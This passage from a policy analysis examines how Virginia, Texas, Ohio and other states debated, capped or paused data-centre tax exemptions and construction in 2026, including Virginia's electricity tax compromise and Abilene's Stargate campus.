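Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature and the governor's office, so they were mostly fighting each other. The Senate's budget would have ended the exemption on 1 January 2027, more than eight years early. It passed with votes from 21 Democrats and seven Republicans, according to *Virginia’s starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers* (Diaz and Levy, 2026). Lucas, who chairs the Senate finance committee, wanted to spend the money on things like teachers' pay, health insurance and child care.

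The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption until 2035 but attach environmental conditions. Operators would have had to remove any fossil-fuel power plants except backup generators from their sites by July 2027, and meet clean-energy targets ten years before the state's largest utility has to. The industry called the conditions unattainable. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026) concluded that the House plan would preserve the exemption only in name.

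Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House leaders argued that repeal would break the state's word. Spanberger said in April that being a reliable partner "matters as much as the incentives we put on the table". The Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Business Community Letter to Conferees and Leadership* (2026) warned that repeal would send an "exceptionally negative message" to companies in other industries. Some legislators who wanted more money from data centres shared the concern. Terry Kilgore, who leads the House Republicans, said Virginia needed to keep its promises to the operators. David Marsden, a Democratic senator, voted for the Senate budget but worried about the message it sent.

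The industry also threatened to withhold investment. Its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, said the tax would "effectively halt investment". STACK Americas, which wants to build a $73 billion campus near Danville in southern Virginia, said it would not go ahead without the exemption. The campus did not yet exist, but Danville's mayor was already pleading with the budget negotiators to support it.

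Lucas thought the companies were bluffing. Virginia had the infrastructure, the water and the land, she said, so "Where are they going?" Data-centre companies had long defended their incentives by threatening to move, but Aton (2026) explains in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that the threat had become less convincing because other states were considering restrictions of their own. A government has less to fear from restricting an industry when several others are doing the same.

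The legislature adjourned in March without passing a budget. Over the next three months the two sides exchanged offers, most of which were more about the size of the bill than about whether to keep the exemption.

| Proposal | Revenue over two years | What would happen to the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's original budget | $1.9 billion | Ends in January 2027 |
| Industry's offer | $1.1 billion | Lasts beyond 2035 |
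| Lucas's reduced demand, April | $1.6 billion | Open to negotiation |
| Senate's fee on emissions, June | $1.7 billion | Continues |
| Final electricity tax | Up to $1.2 billion | Continues on its existing terms |

Lucas and her House counterpart, Luke Torian, announced a compromise on 19 June, and the legislature passed it three days later. Without a budget by 1 July, Virginia would have had its first government shutdown. Lucas still wanted repeal, but said "you gotta give some to get some", according to Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026). The deadline probably helped the exemption survive, since a stand-alone repeal bill would not have put the rest of the state's spending at risk. But such a bill might never have got past the House or the governor, and Lucas would have had less leverage to win a new tax.

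The industry ended up paying slightly more than it had offered and did not get its extension. The Data Center Coalition said Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner", even though its members had kept the whole exemption. If the industry makes the same complaint about a temporary tax as about repeal, legislators will find it hard to judge from its warnings how much damage a policy would do.

### How the electricity tax works

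Operators must pay a tax of 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2028. The state can keep no more than $600 million a year, and refunds any excess in proportion to what each operator paid. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first tax of its kind. Spanberger, who had suggested a tax on consumption in March, claimed some of the credit.

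The industry reaches the cap at about 54.5 terawatt-hours a year ($600 million divided by $0.011 per kilowatt-hour), or 6.2 gigawatts of constant use. JLARC estimated in 2024 that Virginia's data centres used about 5.05 gigawatts, which would raise roughly $490 million a year if that use were constant. Another 1.5 gigawatts was then under construction, which should bring the industry to or near the cap once those buildings are busy.

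Beyond that point, the tax does little to discourage growth. If data centres used an average of 8 gigawatts, the effective rate would fall to about 0.86 cents. A company that used more electricity would still pay a larger share of the $600 million, but the industry's total bill would not rise.

The cap also affects how much the state would lose in a slowdown. The treasury now has a direct interest in data centres continuing to use electricity. But once the industry reaches the cap, new data centres bring in no more of this tax. A freeze on construction would therefore cost the state little electricity tax revenue, while a shutdown of existing sites could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

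### Would repeal have broken a contract?

Most operators' agreements with Virginia probably don't stop the legislature from ending the tax exemption early. Under VEDP's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the standard form from June 2025, any change the legislature makes to the exemption, "including any change to the Sunset Date", automatically amends the agreement. An operator that signs the form therefore accepts that the exemption could end early. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Democrats Fail to Reach Compromise on Data Center Tax Exemption* also found that the existing contracts had clauses allowing such changes, and Stuart made the same point during the budget fight.

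Amazon has a stronger case because, besides its MoU, it negotiated a separate agreement with the state on the assumption that it would get the longer exemption. JLARC warned that removing the extension could affect that agreement and "could be subject to legal challenges". One repeal amendment published by the Virginia General Assembly would have ended both the ordinary and the extended exemption for every operator from January 2027. The legislature could have reduced the legal risk by keeping the extension, but that would have spared one of the largest beneficiaries while taxing its smaller competitors.

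The standard MoU binds the company more tightly than the state. If an operator abandons a project or misses its investment and job targets by the agreed date, it must repay all the tax it has saved. Jobs interrupted by strikes or temporary stoppages still count towards the target, but a long government-imposed slowdown would be harder to fit under those exceptions. A company with a half-built data centre could then owe money to the state that had stopped it from building. The targets are low enough that Amazon or Microsoft would usually meet them early, so the risk falls mainly on smaller operators and new sites.

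The MoU promises operators only tax relief, not planning permission, an electricity connection or a right to expand, so a moratorium on new data centres would not break it. Spanberger's argument about keeping promises would be weaker against a moratorium than it was against repeal, though the companies would surely still make it.

### King George County takes back its approval

One Virginia county did go back on a commitment to Amazon. On 19 December 2023 the board of supervisors in King George, a small rural county, approved an agreement for a campus on the site of a former power station, where Amazon planned to spend up to $6 billion on 17 data centres. Amazon immediately bought the land for almost $169 million and spent another $6 million on the project, according to Government Technology's *Virginia Court Case Could Influence Other Data Center Fights*.

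Two weeks later a newly elected majority took over the board and rescinded the agreement at its first meeting. It also replaced the county attorney with Stuart, the state senator who later supported repeal. The county then threatened to undo part of the site's industrial zoning unless Amazon made more concessions.

This looks like a fast obsolescing bargain, since the county demanded better terms as soon as Amazon had bought land it couldn't move. But Amazon had spent only about 3 percent of the planned $6 billion and could build elsewhere. It went ahead with campuses in four nearby counties. King George gave up, at least for a time, revenue estimated in a 2023 presentation at more than $81 million over two years, or about $40 million a year. That annual figure is about 30 percent of the county's current budget. The estimate comes from the project's supporters and may be too high.

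Amazon sued in May 2025, asking the court to confirm that it had acquired a right to build under the original zoning and to stop the county from changing that zoning. If Amazon wins, the county will have paid for years of litigation and may still get the data centres. The court postponed the trial from May 2026 to September, and in mid-October part of the project was still in litigation, according to All Virginia News' *Amazon changes course on water use for King George data center campus* (2026). By then Amazon was also changing its plans for the site's water supply, after Stuart urged the state to refuse a permit for a well.

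King George County reversed its decision easily but had trouble making the reversal last. Virginia could face a similar problem if it imposed a moratorium. Companies that had already bought land and obtained zoning might claim a right to continue, while those still looking for sites would have a much weaker claim. Exempting approved projects would avoid many lawsuits, but it would also let a lot of construction continue. In September 2024 JLARC counted at least 70 new sites in development, and more than half of them had full local approval or were under construction.

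### A protected subsidy, but no protection for building

Although the exemption survived, developers still dropped projects in the part of Virginia where the industry is strongest. On 2 July, ten days after the legislature passed the compromise, QTS gave up on a 2,100-acre complex beside the Manassas battlefield, ending a legal fight that had lasted years (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*). In October, Amazon dropped plans for data centres on a former university campus in Ashburn, which residents and local officials had opposed (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

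Repeal also would not necessarily have slowed AI. Stuart predicted that it would not slow the industry "one iota", while the Data Center Coalition expected investment to stop. A rough calculation suggests that Stuart was closer to being right, at least for companies in a hurry. A 100-megawatt AI data centre costs about $3 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt that Reuters reported for Stargate UAE. JLARC found that equipment makes up 68 percent of data-centre investment in Virginia, so a 6 percent tax would initially cost about $120 million. Replacing the servers twice at similar prices would bring the total to around $370 million over 15 years. That is less than the $500 million or more that the Carnegie Endowment estimates such a data centre would lose by opening a year late.

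A company would therefore probably pay the tax if Virginia could connect it to the grid a year sooner than anywhere else. If one of the 36 states with a similar exemption could offer power just as quickly, the company would have good reason to go there. Training AI models is especially easy to move because, unlike many cloud services, it doesn't need to be close to customers. Repeal in Virginia alone would mostly have changed where companies trained their models, though it might have delayed them while they found new sites.

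The budget fight gives better evidence for organised beneficiaries and concern about the state's reputation than for the other ways a deal can create lock-in. Electricians, operators and towns hoping for data centres all lobbied against repeal, much as Pierson's work on policy feedback would predict. But the governor and House leaders talked mainly about the state's reliability, and *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (Khalil, 2026) reports that the same argument still dominated the dispute in June. The contracts were a smaller obstacle, except perhaps Amazon's. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because a governor who wants to please an industry can also find it convenient to talk about keeping promises.

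The same groups might not be able to stop a limit on construction. Electricians would probably fight a moratorium harder than they fought repeal, since it would threaten their work more directly. But residents who dislike data centres would also care more about a moratorium than about the sales tax on servers. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, notes that senators from both parties have called for a pause on new development while the state studies its effects on water, electricity and communities. A pause for these local reasons could end once the state had solved its electricity problem, even if the risks from AI had grown.

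### The study due on 15 December

The June compromise left the exemption's future to the Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy, made up of six senators and six delegates, which must report by 15 December 2026. The subcommittee must examine the exemption's costs and benefits, other states' moratoriums and the effect of AI on employment, and recommend ways to raise money directly from the industry, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*. The House had earlier proposed a broader commission that included labour representatives, according to Whiteford's *Virginia Enacts Energy Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, but the final law left them out, so the electricians will have to lobby the subcommittee.

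Torian chairs the subcommittee and Lucas is his deputy, so the two sides of the budget fight are running the study together. At the first meeting, in August, Lucas said she did not intend to back down. By October the House side may have been shifting. Vivian Watts, a senior House Democrat, called the industry a possible "Trojan horse" and said, "We have leverage we never had before" (Kutner 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center*). JLARC's estimate of 22 cents came two weeks later and gives supporters of repeal a much better argument than they had in the spring. Danica Roem, a Democratic senator, has already promised to try again in the 2027 session.

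The expiry dates favour the industry at first, because if the legislature does nothing, the electricity tax will end in June 2028 and the exemption will continue for another seven years. They later favour the industry's opponents, because most operators will need a new law to keep the exemption beyond 2035. Operators will need that law well before 2035, since companies usually compare sites by their costs over 15 to 20 years. JLARC lists letting the exemption expire as one way to slow the industry's growth, and this would require no vote. But any operator that had invested enough to qualify for the 2040 or 2050 date would keep its tax break while its competitors lost theirs.

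## Texas: the Stargate site at Abilene and the state's tax exemption

Loudoun County gains far more from Virginia's data centres than the state treasury does, and the gap between local and state finances is sharper in Texas. Abilene, a city of about 126,000 people three hours' drive west of Dallas, hosts the first Stargate campus and hopes to get up to a third of its property tax revenue from it. The state is giving up billions of dollars in sales tax to subsidise data centres across Texas. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused approvals for new data centres in August 2026, and in November he lost to a Democrat who had called for a moratorium.

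### What the companies promised Abilene

The campus was first planned as a much smaller project to mine cryptocurrency. Lancium, which owns the land, chose Abilene in 2021. Lancium and its customers would invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2021). The developers switched to AI after ChatGPT came out. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, leased part of the land, and by November 2024 the Texas Economic Development Council (2024) reported $3.4 billion and 100 jobs. Two months later President Trump announced Stargate. In May 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) put the investment at $47 billion for eight buildings, with 400 direct jobs. In under four years, the planned investment had grown about twentyfold and the number of planned jobs about sevenfold.

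During 2025, Abilene's city council approved a series of property tax abatements for the project, most of them for 85 percent. Chow (2026), in *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City*, reviewed the agreements and found that the project must spend more than $3 billion and pay over 400 employees $57,600 a year each. The spending condition is easy to meet, since $3 billion is about 6 percent of the planned investment. Officials argued that the project would otherwise go elsewhere, and council member Brian Yates said the choice was "between $4 million or zero".

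Estimates of what the city will collect differ widely. The development corporation expects the city to receive $22.6 million a year for 20 years, equal to 32 percent of its budgeted property tax revenue in 2025. It expects another $18 million a year for Taylor County. But Quartz (2026) reports that the city will collect only 15 percent of the tax for the first ten years, and that the city manager, Robert Hanna, estimated total revenue of about $90 million over 20 years. That averages $4.5 million a year, or about 6 percent of the city's budgeted property tax revenue in 2025. Hanna may have been describing only part of the campus. The development corporation helped to recruit the project, so it has some reason to prefer the larger estimate.

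A city could replace 6 percent of its property tax revenue with a modest tax rise or some cuts, but losing a third would be a crisis. Even the 6 percent is useful to Abilene, which needs $110 million of street repairs. When Chow visited, the city's latest budget had only $7 million for them.

Oracle, which leases the buildings to supply OpenAI with computing, says the project created 9,000 construction jobs and will create 1,000 long-term ones (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*). Nobody seems to have published a count of the permanent workers yet. Crusoe had finished two of the eight buildings by March 2026. At the development corporation's minimum of 50 jobs per building, those two would employ about 100 people. Oracle's 1,000 may include contractors, who make up about half the staff at a typical Virginia data centre.

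The construction workers have brought in money and pushed up rents. Abilene's sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above the average of the previous four years, according to the head of its Chamber of Commerce. By August 2026 the average rent was almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50 percent in a year and higher than in Austin. The data centre isn't the only cause, because the city was already short of about 5,600 homes. A local housing charity says families are turning up at homeless encampments for the first time.

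A slowdown would therefore reduce the income of landlords, hotels and the city treasury, but many tenants would be relieved. Much of that income will be lost anyway when the construction workers finish the campus and leave. A slowdown after that would reduce the city's sales tax revenue less than one that stopped construction halfway.

### OpenAI turns down more buildings

OpenAI and Oracle announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the Abilene site in September 2025 and dropped it early in 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out financing negotiations and OpenAI's changing needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* adds that the extra power was at least a year away, and that OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in a different data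 centre. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. A source told Reuters (2026) that the capacity would go to another Stargate campus.

Meta, with Nvidia's help, considered taking over the expansion site. Microsoft then announced a project next door to OpenAI's on 27 March, three weeks after the news that OpenAI had declined the expansion. Crusoe will build two more data halls and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. The additions would expand the campus from OpenAI's eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts.

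Abilene seems to have lost nothing. Microsoft's project is 50% larger than the one OpenAI turned down, and local officials don't appear to have complained. OpenAI also kept its original eight buildings, so this case doesn't show what would happen if the city's main tenant left. Keegan (2026), in *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft*, counts Abilene as the first of three Stargate retreats, before Britain and Norway, but the effect on Abilene was much milder than the effect on Britain. Abilene had a large site already under construction and a way to generate power there, which made it attractive to Microsoft.

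### How the state exemption grew

Texas created its sales-tax exemption in 2013 and widened it in 2015. Qualifying operators don't pay the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, software, cooling systems, generators or electricity. The owner of a data centre larger than 100,000 square feet must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the area's median salary, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The owner of one larger than 250,000 square feet must invest $500 million, create 40 jobs and pay to reserve 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. The exemption lasts up to 15 years for the smaller data centres and up to 20 for the larger ones.

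The state has repeatedly underestimated the cost:

| When the state made the estimate | Period covered | Forgone state revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–15 budget | $14.6 million |
| 2023 | 2025 | About $130 million |
| 2025 | 2025 | More than $1 billion |
| 2025 | 2028–29 budget | About $3.3 billion |

Texas legislators had a smaller data-centre industry in mind when they created the exemption in 2013. In July 2026, Brad Reynolds, the chief revenue estimator in the office of the comptroller, who runs the state's finances, told the Senate Finance Committee that nine projects had to invest a combined $2.7 billion to qualify and ended up investing more than $9.1 billion, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*. The number of certified data centres also rose, from 35 in a 2023 fiscal note from the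 Texas Legislature to 138 by July 2026.

Sources attach the $3.3 billion projection to different years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) credits it to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. *Texas Takes Aim at Data Centers* (Megally, LeDoux and Ohlenforst, 2026) gives the same amount as the Senate Finance Committee's figure for the cost in the two-year 2028–29 budget, which runs from September 2027 to August 2029. In April 2026 the Texas Tribune reported a nearly identical $3.2 billion, from projections the comptroller's office made in 2025, but described it as the cost over the next two years.

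The Senate's dates fit the annual figures slightly better. The comptroller projects that the exemption will cost about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and nearly $1.8 billion in fiscal 2030. If the cost rises steadily between those years, it will total about $3 billion over fiscal 2027 and 2028, and $3.2 billion over fiscal 2028 and 2029.

The projection is out of date. The comptroller's office approved 59 more data centres in the first seven months of 2026 and expected about ten more each month, and Reynolds said the next estimate would be "significantly higher". The projection also leaves out local tax breaks (Red River Radio, *Lawmakers Question Skyrocketing Costs of Texas Data Center Tax Breaks*, 2026). In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) found 53 local agreements covering 34 data centres. The agreements guaranteed only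 465 jobs in total, and about half had no job requirement. If that total includes Abilene's 400 jobs, the agreements for the other sites guarantee only 65.

### The case for repeal

Texas lets companies claim the exemption immediately and checks later whether they kept their promises. By July 2026 the comptroller's office had audited only 20 data centres, and six had broken the terms. At least four of the six had failed to create the required jobs, even though the minimum is only 20 jobs. Companies that fail an audit must repay the tax. Because so few data centres have been audited, the share in breach across the whole programme could be quite different from six in 20.

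The Data Center Coalition, citing a study it commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, says that data centres paid $4.5 billion in state and local taxes in Texas in 2024 and directly supported more than 103,000 jobs. These figures don't show whether the exemption is worthwhile, because some of the data centres would have come without it. Every Texan's *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers* (2026) cites a Georgia study that found 70 percent of projects there didn't need subsidies. Nathan Jensen, an economic development researcher at the University of Texas, thinks the state could gain financially even if repealing the exemption drove away half the investment, because it would tax the other half in full.

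Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee, voted for the exemption in 2013 and now plans a bill to reform or repeal it in the session that starts in January 2027. Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, report that senators also discussed whether to keep honouring exemptions the state had already granted. Warner and Thornton had a reason to stress the risk, because their law firm had just founded a trade association for Texas data centres and was inviting clients to join. But Huffman's own statements support their general point that the exemption is at risk, and several other senators from both parties were sceptical of it at the hearing.

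The Texas legislature has let a business tax break expire before. Chapter 313, which let manufacturers avoid some school property taxes, became controversial when its cost reached $1 billion a year, and the legislature later replaced it with a less generous programme. The data-centre exemption already costs more than Chapter 313 did. As in Virginia, the data-centre exemption's defenders warn that repeal would harm the state's reputation. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said it would send a "hostile message" to investors.

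### Abbott's pause and the November election

Abbott, who had governed Texas through most of the data-centre boom, changed course quickly in 2026. In June he told regulators to make data centres pay in full for the electrical infrastructure they need. On 3 August he ordered regulators to stop approving data centres until they had audited every project seeking to connect to the grid. Developers would have to disclose their tax breaks, owners, and power and water use, and regulators would refuse a connection to any project that failed the audit, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The grid operator was then tracking more than 1,800 connection requests for a combined 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Abbott said about 90 percent of the new requests were from data centres, most of which will surely never be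 built.

KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. This probably blocked one way of bypassing the grid, since a company that builds its own gas plant, as Microsoft is doing in Abilene, normally needs an air permit.

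Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called in July for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. She won the governorship in November. James Talarico, a Democrat who wanted to end the sales-tax exemption, won a US Senate seat. The new agriculture commissioner, the first Democrat elected to the post in 40 years, also opposed data centres. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters resented giving billions to data centres while the state closed schools for lack of money.

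The election result is weak evidence of what voters thought about data centres. Ruddock notes that statewide races are rarely decided by one issue, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers. Abbott had also adopted much of Hinojosa's position by the time people voted, so fewer of them probably chose between the two on this issue alone. The campaign is better evidence that restricting data centres had become politically safe, because both candidates for governor supported it in a state that was about to overtake Virginia as the country's largest data-centre market. Nearly 60 percent of the data centres planned or under construction were in state House districts that had voted for Trump and elected a Republican, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

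The winners lack the power to do everything they promised. As a US senator, Talarico cannot vote on a Texas sales tax, though he could vote for a national moratorium. Hinojosa can continue the pause through state agencies, as Abbott did, but only the legislature can repeal the exemption. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts expect Democratic victories in several governors' races to slow construction.

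### Do Abilene and Texas want opposite things?

Abilene and the state have opposite interests in the exemption. Texas forgoes sales tax on every server installed at the campus, while the city and county collect property tax on those servers, even after the abatement, so Abilene would like the state to keep the exemption.

If a slowdown stopped companies from buying servers, Texas would lose no sales tax on them, because exempt operators don't pay it. Repealing the exemption would therefore give the state a direct interest in scaling that it lacks now. One senator on the finance committee has already noted how much flexibility the extra billions would give the legislature. Once Texas had budgeted that money for schools or tax cuts, a cap on new chips would cause a budget shortfall.

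Abilene would also lose revenue under a cap on new chips, even if its data centre kept running. Most of an AI data centre's taxable value is in its equipment, which loses value as it ages. OpenAI's eight buildings should hold about 400,000 chips. If the cap prevented anyone from replacing them, the city's revenue from the site would probably shrink within a few years, though a shortage of new chips might slow the decline by making old ones more valuable.

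School districts are likely to be more influential defenders of data centres than Abilene, because every legislator has them in their constituency. A study by the economics firm TXP estimates that Texas data centres will pay $5.1 billion a year in local property taxes by 2028, about three-quarters of which would go to schools (Trapnell 2026, *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028*). A business group that promotes data centres commissioned the study, so the total may be too high. The state gains too, because it generally pays less aid to districts that raise more themselves.

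The state has far more power to slow construction than its cities and counties do. Texas counties usually can't block a data centre. Cities can use zoning to block one, but developers increasingly choose land outside city limits. Abilene could refuse further buildings, but it would find it very hard to close those it has already approved. Governor Abbott held up hundreds of projects with a letter to two agencies, without needing a vote or a budget deal.

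In Texas too, a long pause would probably deter developers more than repealing the tax exemption would. Losing the exemption would cost a 100-megawatt AI data centre roughly $425 million over 15 years, assuming power at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is a little more than losing Virginia's would cost, because Texas's also covers electricity, but it is less than the likely cost of opening a year late. Developers could avoid either a pause or repeal by building in another state, if they could find power there as quickly.

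A pause on new connections might benefit Abilene. Campuses that already have power, like Abilene's, would be scarcer and more valuable, and the city would face less competition for the next expansion. Abilene's leaders could support that kind of slowdown while strongly opposing a limit on chips.

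## States that cut their incentives, and the votes of November 2026

Several states that had tried for years to attract data centres had cut back their sales-tax exemptions by late 2026, though Texas and Virginia still had theirs. On 3 November, voters in dozens of towns restricted or banned data centres. These reversals are the strongest evidence so far against political lock-in, because they came quickly and some of the politicians who had promoted data centres led them. But most of the states that cut their exemptions let companies with existing agreements keep their terms.

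### How five states treated existing deals

| State | Change in 2026 | Companies that already had the tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Governor stopped new exemptions in May | Keep it, in some cases for new buildings too |
| Arizona | Budget froze new exemptions until mid-2029 | Keep it |
| Illinois | Governor stopped new agreements from July | Apparently keep it |
| Washington | Law ended relief on replacement servers from July | Pay tax when they replace servers |
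| North Carolina | Budget deal to end relief on electricity | Would lose that relief but keep at least two other tax breaks |

Ohio changed course because of the cost. In 2024 the state forecast that its data-centre tax exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025. The actual cost in 2025 was nearly $1.6 billion, almost twelve times the forecast, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026). State representative David Thomas complained that legislators had learnt of the higher cost from the newspaper, Argus Media reported.

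The $1.6 billion figure passes a rough check. Signal Ohio, the news site that broke the story, gives the state's sales tax rate as 5.75 percent. At that rate, the $554 million lost in 2024 and the $1.6 billion lost in 2025 imply about $37 billion of untaxed purchases. Governor Mike DeWine also put data-centre investment over those two years at about $37 billion. He may have taken his figure from the same tax records, so the match shows only that the numbers are consistent. The forecast and the final figure may cover slightly different twelve-month periods, but the cost in 2024 was already four times the forecast. Localities lost sales tax too, and Policy Matters Ohio's *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026) puts the total cost for 2025 closer to $2 billion.

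In 2025 DeWine, a Republican, had vetoed the legislature's attempt to end the exemption, citing high-tech jobs and billions of dollars of construction work, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. On 27 May 2026 he told the state's tax credit authority to stop taking new applications while a legislative committee studied the industry. He still called the investment worthwhile and said the pause was not a ban on building. The state chamber of commerce and the building unions objected, much as their counterparts had in Virginia, but they had little chance to stop him because he did not need a vote or a budget deal.

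The pause did not affect any of Ohio's 21 existing agreements. Those with Amazon, Meta and Google last 40 years, provided the companies invest what they promised. Amazon signed its agreement in 2014 and can use it anywhere in the state. Ohio expected to give up $77 million in return for $1.1 billion of investment. Amazon now plans to invest $23 billion by 2029, and Policy Matters Ohio estimates that the tax break could cost 20 times the original figure. New buildings qualify without further approval. Some of the companies best able to build huge AI data centres in Ohio can therefore keep building them tax-free into the 2050s, while newcomers have to pay the tax.

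Even the repeal that DeWine vetoed would have spared these companies. *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks* (Schiller, 2026) suggests getting round the agreements with a new tax on data-centre equipment, much as Virginia taxed electricity instead of ending its exemption. Ohio's legislators have not passed even a modest permanent change, and in June they deadlocked over how much of the tax break to keep (Tomich, 2026, *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers*). A bipartisan bill to stop new exemptions had its first Senate hearing in November, but *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (The Columbus Focal, 2026) says it is unlikely to pass.

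Arizona's Republican legislature and Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, agreed on a three-year freeze that covers only new incentives (Blasdell, 2026, *Hobbs signs $18.3B bipartisan budget*). Companies had about two weeks to apply before it began, and they submitted more than 100 applications (The Phoenix Focal, 2026, *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks*). The Phoenix Focal later reported that the tax exemption will still cost a record $56 million this year, 40 percent more than last year. Hobbs expects the freeze to save $57 million (Iversen, 2026, *Katie Hobbs*). If that is the total for all three years, the freeze would save $19 million a year, about a third of what the exemption now costs.

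The rush in Arizona suggests that if a government announces a construction moratorium in advance and exempts approved projects, developers will have a strong incentive to get approval for sites they might otherwise have left for later. DeWine left companies almost no time to apply, but Governor J. B. Pritzker of Illinois gave them nearly four weeks. After the legislature failed to act, he announced on 5 June that his commerce department would stop processing agreements on 1 July, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. Schiller says the pause will last two years. The Illinois programme had required companies to invest at least $250 million but create only 20 jobs.

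Washington was tougher on companies that had already built. In April 2026 it ended the tax exemption for replacement servers but kept it for the first servers in a new data centre. Legislators saw replacements as less likely to bring new development, according to Venable. This is close to Vernon's obsolescing bargain, since the state kept the incentive for newcomers while taxing companies whose buildings could no longer move. Governor Bob Ferguson's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. In December he proposed ending the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise just over $25 million a year, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. If both estimates are right, most of the subsidy was going to existing sites.

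North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, asked legislators to phase out every tax exemption for large data centres by 2032. Their budget deal in July would end only the electricity exemption, which costs the state about $20 million a year, according to Skibell (2026), in *North Carolina budget deal*. Existing data centres would presumably start paying the tax too, since it applies to their monthly bills.

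These cuts make data centres more expensive, but none of them stops anyone from building one. They also show that governments are much more willing to refuse new deals than to break existing ones.

### Governors who changed position, and one who didn't

In 2025 Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promoted Amazon's plan to build $20 billion of AI infrastructure as the "largest private sector investment in the history of Pennsylvania". By August 2026 his Republican opponent was campaigning to halt data-centre development, and Shapiro accused "predatory developers" of trying to bully local officials. He signed an executive order with strict requirements on energy costs, jobs, transparency and the environment, and gave municipalities more say over projects, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

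Shapiro's order restricted developers without banning data centres, so he could be tough on the industry and still take credit for Amazon's investment. The legislature may go further. Schiller reports that both chambers voted separately, by large majorities, to repeal the state's tax exemption. They have not agreed on a common bill, but Democrats won full control of the state government in November, which should make agreement easier.

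Georgia shows how a local dispute can prompt an attempt to change state policy. Senator Matt Brass, a Republican, voted for the state's tax exemption for data centres in 2018 and led the effort to end it in 2026. In between, a developer proposed a $17 billion campus down the road from his home, and thousands of residents organised against it. Their opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue", he said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). His bill, which the state Senate passed in March, would have ended the exemption only for future projects, but a union leader still called it a broken promise because the exemption was supposed to last until 2032.

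Maine's bill to stop construction of large data centres until November 2027 had seemed likely to become the first statewide moratorium, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on 24 April, and the legislature did not override her. Five days later she set up an advisory council on data centres. Maine has never been a major data-centre market, so it's hard to attribute the veto to lock-in. A state with no data-centre investment to protect can still reject a moratorium because it hopes to attract some.

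Governors' vetoes have protected data centres in three states, but that protection may last only until the governor leaves office or faces a difficult election. DeWine paused new exemptions in Ohio about a year after his veto. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a repeal in 2024, and his elected successor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause construction. So does Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills, according to Ruddock.

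### The votes of 3 November

Communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Ruddock counts thirteen states that held direct votes, perhaps because she includes votes from earlier in the year.

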